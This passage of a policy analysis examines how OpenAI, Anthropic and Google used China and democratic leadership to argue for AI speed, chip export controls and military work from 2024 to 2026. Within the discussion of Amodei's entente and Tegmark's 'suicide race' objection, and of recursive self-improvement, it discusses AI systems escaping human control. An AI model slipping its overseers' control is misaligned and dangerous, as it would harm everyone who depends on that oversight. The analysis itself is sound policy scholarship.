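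The infrastructure campaign soon caused OpenAI some embarrassment. After an OpenAI official's remarks about federal guarantees drew criticism, Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to The National's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says he doesn't want US guarantee for AI investment* (2025). His statement is hard to reconcile with the Blueprint's call for "federal backstops" for AI infrastructure, or with the guarantees Lehane had supported in March. But the guarantees in the October letter were for American manufacturers, and Altman was speaking only of OpenAI's own data centres.

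### The five questions

OpenAI's argument for moving quickly changed little from July 2024 to October 2025. The company said that America was ahead, that China intended to overtake it, and that the winner would shape how the world uses AI. From January 2025, it gave economic growth almost equal weight.

OpenAI said less about what the lead was for. Altman's article comes closest to the extended case, because he connected democratic leadership with reducing AI's risks and with talks on catastrophic danger. In the March 2025 submission, Lehane presented the lead as serving prosperity, freedom and national security, and did not discuss alignment or the loss of control over AI systems. He proposed no safety work or domestic rules that America could use its lead to pursue, whereas Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that a lead would give the country room to regulate its own companies. By the definitions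 used here, the China argument had replaced the safety-first case in that document.

The Charter had treated safety as a goal and a reason to stop competing. OpenAI's policy papers of 2025 still discussed safety, but mostly as a means to other ends. They presented testing as a way for the government to understand foreign and domestic models and for the company to gain relief from state law. None of these papers contains a condition under which OpenAI would slow its development of more capable models. In 2023 the company had wanted officials to have insight into large training runs, but in 2025 it wanted the government to help build power plants, buy AI, open foreign markets and limit state regulation.

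OpenAI wrote these papers to lobby an administration that had asked about dominance, and they do not describe everything the company was doing. A month before the March submission, OpenAI (2025) reported to the Paris AI summit on its voluntary safety commitments, including its work to protect advanced models and disrupt their misuse. The company still had a safety programme, but it no longer used that programme to explain to the White House why it should be building AGI.

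### China in OpenAI's statements of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI made its national security argument more general. Amnesty International had asked about military uses of OpenAI's products. In a letter to Amnesty of 12 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that many states and non-state actors were already developing and deploying AI, and that the technology could help democratic societies protect people and deter aggression. Like Bostrom, OpenAI argued from the assumption that the technology would spread anyway.

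Two months later, OpenAI announced new principles for such work in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The principles do not name China, but in them OpenAI warned that if "authoritarian states" obtained advanced AI and America and its allies did not, the balance of power could shift against democracy and human rights. It also wrote that giving any government powerful AI, even a democratic one, risks concentrating power, a danger the 2025 papers had associated mainly with China.

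OpenAI now acknowledged that some important partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". In those cases it would consider strategic alignment, human rights, oversight and the project's risks, and it might suspend or end a partnership if a government's conduct continued to conflict with OpenAI's principles. This described partnerships like the one with the UAE more candidly than the earlier phrase "rooted in democratic values".

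OpenAI loosened its limits on military work between October 2024 and July 2026. In October 2024, its policies barred anyone from using its technology to develop weapons or harm people. By July 2026, it had an agreement with the Pentagon, and its principles did not rule out offensive military operations or help with choosing targets, provided that people exercised appropriate judgment over the use of force.

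## Anthropic's case for a coalition of democracies and for chip export controls, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own plan for democratic leadership in October 2024, three months after Altman's article in the Washington Post. The plan takes up only a few paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty if everything goes well. Over the next year, Anthropic repeatedly asked the US government to carry out one part of the plan, restricting China's access to chips. By September 2025 the company was also refusing to sell its services to Chinese-owned firms, wherever they operated.

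### The entente strategy

Amodei used "powerful AI" to mean a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work on its own for days or weeks. It could also run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He was confident that it would improve human health, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace, because it would also give autocrats much better propaganda and surveillance. He concluded that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

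His best guess at how to achieve this was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would first gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if temporary, by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly (training ever larger models on more chips), and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

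The coalition would then use AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. It would also offer a carrot by sharing the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer and giving up the competition. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

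The final bargain is the hardest part to imagine working, because a government that gives up competing in AI has to trust the coalition to keep sharing the benefits once it can no longer build its own AI, and the coalition has to be sure that its rival has really stopped. Amodei doesn't propose a guarantee for the rival or inspections for the coalition, though he admits that the plan would take "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick". Still, he went further than Altman had in July by describing how the rivalry could end.

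### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, called the entente a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He wrote that both sides in a suicide race lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

He reasoned that if the West scales quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety to win. He also argued that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever finishes first will probably build a system that nobody controls, and it will hardly matter which country that is. As evidence, he pointed out that forecasts for AGI had shortened from decades to years, while alignment had proved harder than many researchers expected. He added that most of the work companies call alignment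 trains models to avoid bad outputs, which may not change the models' goals.

Tegmark proposed that countries should instead develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as developing medicines or preventing road deaths. Each country would adopt binding safety standards in its own interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could build AGI only after giving quantitative safety guarantees, comparable to the failure rates that regulators demand for jet engines. Once the United States and China both had such standards, he expected them to harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow.

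Amodei's essay partly answers Tegmark's criticism. Amodei was describing a world in which things go right, and he noted that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". He also thought market forces made the basic development of AI look inevitable, in which case companies would race with or without an entente. Scaling quickly is the only one of the coalition's three methods that adds directly to the speed that worries Tegmark, while denying chips to China slows one of the competitors.

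Setting alignment aside is reasonable in an essay about benefits, but a strategy for reaching powerful AI first has to cover the possibility that nobody can control that AI. The point about chips is stronger, but it supports export controls, not "scaling quickly".

By Tegmark's account, Amodei agrees that smarter-than-human machines could take over and merely predicts that their developers will not lose control. A reader who commented on *The Hopium Wars* thought the main question was whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Whether an entente lowers the total risk depends on the answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without an entente there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI and a 50% chance of lasting authoritarian rule, that the two outcomes are equally bad, and that the entente cuts the chance of authoritarian rule to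 10%. The total chance of disaster then falls from 60% to 30% if racing raises the chance of losing control to 20%, but climbs to 90% if racing raises it to 80%.

Tegmark's alternative depends on the same estimate, because governments will adopt his standards out of self-interest only if they share his view of the danger. A government that believed it could control AGI would see a rival's restraint as an opportunity.

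### Three dynamics of cost

Amodei wrote about chips again on 6 January 2025 in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a Wall Street Journal article he wrote with Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. They called for strong export controls and described a chance to give the United States and the free world a historic advantage. Later that month DeepSeek released R1, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Many commentators thought a Chinese company had shown that frontier AI could be cheap, which would make chip controls look pointless.

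In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that R1 made the controls more important. He began by describing three dynamics that determine the cost of AI.

- **Scaling laws.** Models improve smoothly as companies spend more on training. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.
- **Shifting the curve.** Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result for less. An idea that doubles efficiency lets a company reach the 40% level for $5 million. Amodei's team had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms brought a gain of about 1.68 times a year. By 2025, with hardware included, he guessed that the figure was about four times a year.
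- **Shifting the paradigm.** Occasionally developers find a new kind of training to scale up. In 2024 it was reinforcement learning, which they used to train models to reason step by step. Companies had spent so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains.

DeepSeek could build R1 because every company was still at an early stage of the new approach to training models to reason, when any company with a strong base model could add reasoning cheaply. DeepSeek had such a model in V3, released a month earlier, which Amodei considered the real innovation.

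DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. Amodei objected to comparing this with the billions that American companies were spending, because the $6 million covered a single training run and the billions were whole companies' total spending. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier, and he wrote that it remained notably ahead of V3 in many tests. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that number was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had.

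Amodei also calculated that V3 was no cheaper than expected from the trend in costs. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less. V3 was weaker by roughly another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. If "a few" means three, Sonnet cost $30 million and V3 was five times cheaper, which is well within the trend. The calculation is a little generous, because Amodei wrote that V3 matched American models that were only seven to ten months older. With that gap, the same calculation gives a fall of 4.5 to 6.3 times, which V3 still fits. A bigger weakness is that the fourfold rate was his guess, and he had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

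### What cheaper training does to a fixed stock of chips

Amodei argued that being without chips becomes a greater handicap as training gets cheaper. In his account, companies spend the savings on smarter models, because greater intelligence is worth so much to them, and each chip then achieves more.

Suppose China has 50,000 chips, as many as DeepSeek reportedly had, and that training a model with some dangerous capability takes one million chips running for 100 days. If the computing power needed for that capability falls by three-quarters each year, a 100-day run needs 250,000 chips after one year and 62,500 after two. After about two years and two months, China can train the model with its original 50,000 chips. This assumes that China learns of every improvement as soon as American labs do.

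Meanwhile, an American lab with a million chips has gained just as much from efficiency. It can now train a model that would once have needed 20 million chips, so it is still far ahead. Amodei is right that efficiency doesn't cancel the advantage of having more chips. But in this example the controls only delay China's access to the dangerous capability by 26 months, and their value for safety depends on what the leading country does with that time.

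### A world with one AI power or two

Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", with such AI in both countries. Amodei feared that China could direct more talent and money to military uses of AI and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead.

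Amodei argued that if China could not get millions of chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have these models. He thought they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI. He believed that only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting the chips.

His idea of a lasting lead is hard to combine with using the lead for safety. It relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with less and less human work. A country that spends its spare months checking its models is not using those months to extend its lead, and extending the lead means speeding up just when the models are becoming hardest to supervise.

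Amodei wrote in a footnote that the controls were meant to stop China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it AI's benefits in science, medicine and quality of life, which he thought everyone should be able to share. He didn't regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but he worried that they answered to an authoritarian government. However, a ban on chip exports restricts both uses, because the same data centre can serve medical research and military planning. To get the benefits without the chips, China would have to use someone else's models.

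Amodei did not expect smuggling to defeat the controls. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, but hardly $10 billion. DeepSeek's reported stock of chips seemed to him to show that the controls were working. If they had failed completely, he reasoned, the company would have owned only H100s, the top chip of that generation, which the United States had never allowed into China. Instead, it reportedly had a mixture that included H800s and H20s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first rules, and the United States banned it in October 2023. The H20, which is less efficient for training but good at running models, was still legal, and Amodei wanted to ban it too.

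Nvidia usually argues that such bans create customers for Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, put this to Amodei in February 2025. Amodei replied that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. His case for controls therefore depends heavily on his forecast, because if powerful AI comes in the late 2030s, the controls will have helped China build a chip industry before then.

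### Anthropic's requests to the White House

On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) replied to the Trump administration's call for AI policy proposals, a week before OpenAI did. Anthropic's requests fall into four groups.

| Purpose | What Anthropic asked the government to do |
|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Keep the AI Safety Institute and its agreements with companies; develop national security tests for powerful models; give testers classified computing facilities; hire a team of specialists |
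| Keeping chips from China | Ban exports of the H20; require anti-smuggling agreements from high-risk countries before they host more than 50,000 American chips; let countries in the middle tier buy fewer chips without a licence; give export enforcement more money |
| Protecting labs from theft | Share intelligence with labs; speed up security clearances; set security standards for the computers that train and run models |
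| Building and using more AI | Add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027; use AI wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video; collect better data on AI's economic effects |

The testing requests draw most on the safety-first case. They mainly concern abilities that a terrorist or a hostile state could use, especially in biology and hacking. Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It had also found that R1 answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the questioner clearly meant harm. Anthropic believed the government should require companies to test their models if there was evidence of critical risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic didn't ask for relief from state laws in return.

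These requests were still weaker than what Amodei had asked of the Senate in 2023, when he wanted checkpoints during training and accepted that they might slow AI development substantially. In March 2025 Anthropic proposed no checkpoints and no test result that would stop a company from continuing. Only one request, the last in the list on protecting labs, concerned models that might escape human control. It was for a study of the security needed to keep control of "highly agentic models", meaning those that act largely on their own.

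Anthropic's request for electricity would speed up AI development in the United States. The company expected that by 2027 training one frontier model would take about five gigawatts. It warned that without more power, American companies might postpone research or move to authoritarian countries with cheap energy, where their models could be stolen. The risk of theft is a good reason to prefer American data centres to foreign ones, but it doesn't show how many should be built or how soon.

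The White House published its AI Action Plan in July. In its response, Anthropic welcomed the plan's focus on infrastructure, federal use of AI and stronger safety testing, and noted that many of the recommendations matched its own. It wrote that strict export controls and standards for transparency about AI development were still needed.

### The diffusion rule and Nvidia's reply

On 29 April 2025 Anthropic wrote to the Commerce Department to defend the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) begins with the problem that China can still buy chips through shell companies in other countries if controls apply to China alone. The rule required licences worldwide, and Anthropic wanted to keep it in force without a pause and to tighten it. Countries in the middle of the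 rule's three tiers could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review. Anthropic proposed lowering that limit but letting these countries buy more chips in total if they signed agreements against smuggling. OpenAI had also wanted to keep the three tiers, but mainly so that America could sell more widely.

Anthropic described higher stakes in this document, predicting that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". It also cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet's progress in biology again. It had used that result in March to argue for testing all powerful models, including its own, but now used it to argue for keeping the technology out of the wrong hands.

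The evidence that controls had worked was mixed. Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as acknowledging that the embargo on high-end chips was a constraint, which is persuasive because he had no obvious reason to help the controls' supporters. According to figures Anthropic cited from the research group Epoch AI, American labs were increasing the computing power they used for training about fivefold a year, while Chinese labs had managed only threefold a year since late 2021. Over three years, that difference would widen the gap between them by a factor of 4.6. But the Chinese slowdown began almost a year before the broad American controls of October 2022, so it must have had some other cause as well.

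Anthropic also predicted that by 2027, training could cost ten times as much in countries using older, permitted chips as in countries using the latest ones. It attributed this to steady improvement in chips, whose power had doubled about every two years. At that rate, a tenfold gap means the chips are almost seven years apart. Two more years of progress would only double the existing gap, so the prediction holds only if permitted chips were already far behind.

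Anthropic's claims about smuggling drew the most attention. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a public summary of the company's argument, mentioned smugglers who had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed graphics chips with live lobsters. According to *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025), Nvidia answered that American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way, and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators. Anthropic replied that national security was more important than any single company's interest and that the smuggling was well documented.

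Both stories come from real customs cases, so Nvidia was wrong to treat them as inventions. TechSpot traced them to a woman who entered China with 202 Intel processors under a false belly, and to two people in Hong Kong who tried to smuggle 70 computer display cards along with 617 pounds of lobsters. But the woman was carrying ordinary computer processors, so her case shows little about the supply of AI chips.

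The larger cases that Anthropic cited also vary in relevance. A South Korean company had sent China 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each. An H100 costs more than $23,000 by Anthropic's figures, so these were not top AI chips. A case in Singapore was much more relevant, because prosecutors there alleged a fraud involving $390 million worth of servers, which Anthropic described as a scheme to get Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

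Legal sales were far larger than any of these cases. Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, worth $12 billion, and Chinese firms had ordered 1.3 million more before the US government restricted the chip in April 2025. The H20 was weaker than the chips American labs used, but on these figures, closing the H20 loophole mattered much more than catching smugglers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China (Droulers, 2025). Later cases showed that export violations were common in the wider industry. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in American penalties over semiconductor technology sent to China in the twelve months to May 2026. The largest, $252 million, was for chipmaking equipment that Applied Materials had shipped through a Korean subsidiary. Another was against a company whose employees had passed on chip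 design technology. These cases support Anthropic's request for better enforcement, but they do not show whether finished AI chips were diverted.

Huang also objected on strategic grounds. He told members of Congress that American chipmakers were being pushed out of China and that the Diffusion Rule would force them to retreat from the rest of the world as well, leaving customers to Huawei. This is a better argument against a worldwide rule than against controls on China, because American chipmakers can keep customers in countries such as India or Poland without strengthening the main rival. The two companies also had opposite commercial interests, since Nvidia wanted to sell more chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use them. The administration dropped the Diffusion Rule that month.

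### Refusing Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic had never offered its services in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever the organisation operates. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time an American AI company had limited sales in this way.

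Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want. A subsidiary might therefore use Claude to build applications for the Chinese military. It might also help Chinese labs catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) linked the decision to Amodei's calls for technological sanctions after DeepSeek's release.

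The ban is evidence that Anthropic meant what it had told the government, because this time it was giving up its own customers, although keeping Claude's outputs from competitors was also in its commercial interest. But the ban is hard to reconcile with the aim in Amodei's footnote. It cuts off a Chinese-owned hospital group as well as a defence contractor, and Anthropic did not announce an exception for medicine or science. Anthropic would reply that it cannot tell which customers Beijing will one day call on. That may be true, but the company was still withholding AI's benefits, at least until China accepted the entente's bargain.

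### What the lead was for

In these documents, Anthropic's reason for being first was that an authoritarian government with powerful AI could dominate other countries and its own citizens. In their February conversation, Schneider asked Amodei how he had come to favour export controls after long warning about racing. Amodei answered that the race is worst when the two countries are nearly level, because neither can then risk stopping. If the United States is two years ahead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making its own systems safe. His argument for a lead extends the safety argument, since the lead would provide time for specific safety work.

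He expected to need "some amount of acceleration" as well as export controls, but admitted that the more a country accelerates, the less time it has to be careful.

Export controls slow a rival, but they do not by themselves justify moving quickly at home. The better they work, the weaker the case for speed becomes, because a country two years ahead has less need to hurry than one two months ahead. "Scaling quickly" and the 50 gigawatts therefore need a separate justification. The economic benefits of AI or the needs of safety research might provide one, but the danger of a Chinese lead does so only to the extent that controls fail.

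Anthropic left the six months out of both its submissions to the government. In March, safety was still partly a goal, because Anthropic wanted officials to test American models as well as foreign ones. But it wanted the lead for American dominance and prosperity. In the April comment, the China argument replaced the safety-first case entirely. By September, Anthropic was writing that the safety of AI development requires a collective commitment to prevent "its misuse by authoritarian adversaries", which makes safety mostly a matter of who has the technology.

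Amodei's essays of October 2024 and January 2025, Anthropic's submissions of March and April 2025 and its September announcement contain no condition under which the company would slow down. Amodei came closest to giving one when he told Schneider that a truly convincing demonstration that AI threatened civilisation might change things, but that the existing arguments were nowhere near strong enough to make two rival superpowers pause. He said that the "number one task" of people who wanted a pause "should be to develop that evidence". He was willing to try for agreements with China that might make AI 10% safer, and he hoped that DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's safety methods.

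Two years earlier, Anthropic had written in *Core views* that it should assume it might be in a dangerous scenario until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. This put the burden of proof on those who thought it safe to continue. In 2025 Amodei put it on those who wanted to stop, though he was discussing what would persuade governments rather than how one company should behave.

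## Google's 2025 revision of its AI principles

Google began using the language of democratic leadership on 4 February 2025, four months after Amodei described his entente. Its announcement that day included new AI principles that dropped a list of technologies, including weapons, that Google had refused to build since 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic had been arguing about who should develop advanced AI first and how quickly, whereas Google's list concerned how its AI could be used. Dropping the list mattered most for Google's military work.

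### The list of 2018

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help select targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google gave in and decided not to renew the contract. Pichai published the company's AI principles days after Google confirmed that decision, CBS News reported in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

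Pichai set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research". He also named four kinds of technology that Google would not design or deploy: weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

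Google's original principles still allowed military work. The company planned to keep helping armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The weapons clause covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It may not have ruled out Maven, because software that sorts drone footage doesn't itself injure anyone, although the military used the results in targeting. Google also warned on one of its developer sites that "this list may evolve".

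DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, had made stricter promises, Alex Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026, quotes co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that the terms of the sale barred DeepMind's technology from all military and intelligence work. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

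### What changed in February 2025

Hassabis, by then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. The new principles replaced the seven objectives with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The full text, Google's *AI Principles*, has no list of excluded uses.

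| Subject | Principles of June 2018 | Principles of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Google will not build technologies likely to cause overall harm; where the risk is material, benefits must substantially outweigh it | Google will develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| Weapons | Google will not build them | Nothing |
| Surveillance | Google will not build technologies for surveillance that violates international norms | Nothing specific |
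| International law and human rights | Google will not build technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Google will use human oversight, due diligence and feedback to align with them |

Google weighs benefits against risks in almost the same way in both versions. But in 2018 it ruled out some uses whatever their benefits, while under the 2025 version it would assess everything case by case. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that the company would consider whether a project needed custom research or only widely available general-purpose technology. Google had considered that in 2018 too, alongside its list of prohibited uses. The firm prohibitions Hassabis and Manyika mentioned were in Google's product policies and terms of use, such as the ban on illegal use.

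Hassabis and Manyika attributed the revision partly to how common AI had become and to the standards that governments and international bodies had since published. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership, without naming a rival country, and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They said companies and governments with these values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

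This reasoning does not justify the change it accompanied. Google was already working with the military under the old principles, so supporting national security did not by itself require dropping the list. Hassabis and Manyika could have argued that democratic armies would be at a disadvantage if only their opponents had AI weapons, and that elected governments should decide such things instead of companies. That is a serious argument for removing the clause on weapons, but a weak one for removing the clause on surveillance, because a country guided by respect for human rights should not need surveillance that violates international norms.

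### Objections and Google's answer

The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some Google staff, objected the same day. Its president, the software engineer Parul Koul, complained in *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025) that Google had acted without consulting employees or the public. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, called the decision a "dangerous precedent" in the organization's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025).

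Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) predicted a "race to the bottom" and argued that a company's ability to drop its own prohibitions overnight shows why voluntary rules cannot replace law. Human Rights Watch admitted it was unclear how closely Google had followed the old principles, but employees could at least cite them when they objected to a project.

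Google did not publicly defend the removal itself. Hassabis and Manyika's post did not mention it, as three Democratic senators pointed out in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025). The senators asked Google why it had made the change and whether it was developing anything that could be considered a weapon. When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Google spokesperson sent the same post (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

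Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", a remark that Turner challenged inside the company. The remark is defensible if Hassabis meant the weighing of benefits and risks, but it is wrong about the text as a whole.

### Google's submission to the White House

Google and OpenAI both answered the Trump administration's call for proposals on 13 March 2025. Google's 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions China in only one passage, about patents. Google noted that American patents granted to Chinese applicants had risen by more than 30% in a year. It worried that foreign owners could use patents granted in error to obstruct American AI companies, and it wanted to keep a procedure for challenging such patents.

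Google wrote that the country was in a "global AI competition" and that its lead was "not assured", but it presented that lead mainly as a matter of economic growth and scientific progress. This emphasis was unusual. The law and policy site Just Security compared the submissions and found concern about China's progress in nearly all of them.

Google made many of the same requests as OpenAI: federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models, permission to train on copyrighted work, faster government purchasing and more electricity for data centres. OpenAI had tied nearly all of its requests to China. Google did not tie these requests to China, which suggests that the companies had sufficient reasons other than China to want these policies.

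The two companies that had written most about China wanted to keep the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule. Google, one of the largest cloud providers, objected to the rule because it would place "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". But it supported more money and better technology for the agency that enforces export controls, including for work against smuggling.

Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It wanted the government to be able to run voluntary tests of frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under its proposal, other countries would accept the results, so a company whose models were tested at home could also sell them abroad. In a passage about foreign regulation, Google added that governments should generally not impose checkpoints on model development. Amodei had asked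 the Senate for such checkpoints in 2023.

Google also recommended that the US government preserve its existing restrictions on how national security agencies use AI. Google had dropped its own restrictions five weeks earlier. The two decisions are consistent if Google thought governments should set the limits on military AI. But an administration can loosen its rules, and Google would then have no written limit of its own.

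### Military contracts after the revision

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Intercept later sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that each deal was worth up to $200 million and that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage". The intended applications ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Google's old principles would have allowed the logistics work but would probably have ruled out some of the warfighting.

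Google's Gemini models also power GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. It had 80,000 users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

Google went further on 27 April 2026, when it signed an agreement for classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on the day of the agreement that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed a letter asking Pichai to keep the company's models out of classified work, because such systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes.

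The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Next Web, the agreement advises against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, but this advice does not bind the government, which can also ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings. Google said it was proud to support national security as part of "a broad consortium" of companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that a spokesperson repeated the company's view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

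The 2018 list would not have prevented Google from selling Gemini to the Pentagon, because injuring people is not Gemini's principal purpose. But Google would have had to exclude some lawful uses from the contract, such as weapons and any surveillance that American law permits but that violates international norms. On the reported terms, Google accepted "any lawful government purpose", which made legality the only binding limit. The contract was not public, and The Intercept was still waiting for it in September.

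Google still turned down some weapons work after the revision. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. The withdrawal fits the distinction Hassabis and Manyika drew between custom projects and general-purpose technology, and it shows that case-by-case review can still lead to a refusal. The problem with the distinction is that a company usually knows much less about how a customer uses a general-purpose model, particularly on a classified network, than about what a custom project is for.

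Fortune (2026) contrasted this staff protest, which failed, with the 2018 protest that ended Google's part in Maven. The missing list may have weakened the employees' position, but so may the smaller number of signatures, just under 600 compared with several thousand in 2018. Google also had reason to fear retaliation, because the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after its refusal. One of Google's directors resigned over the military contracts in June, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026). *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes) reported that two more researchers had left by October.

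Turner, who also resigned in June, had tried to get binding terms into the agreement. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never told Turner what they thought of it. Turner concluded that having well-meaning people "at the table", as Hassabis once described his own role, does not work without binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. His account is one-sided, and he concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse.

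### Hassabis on racing

Ten days after Google published the new principles, Axios ran *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), an interview Hassabis had given at the Paris AI summit. He warned that the more AI development becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. He said rules had to be international because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". He had no specific plan for creating such rules, and the summit had just ended with the United States and Britain refusing to sign its declaration.

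Amodei wanted democracies to lead and also wanted an agreement with everyone else, and those aims are compatible. But Hassabis described competition between nations as a danger in Paris, just after signing a post that cited it as a reason to revise Google's principles.

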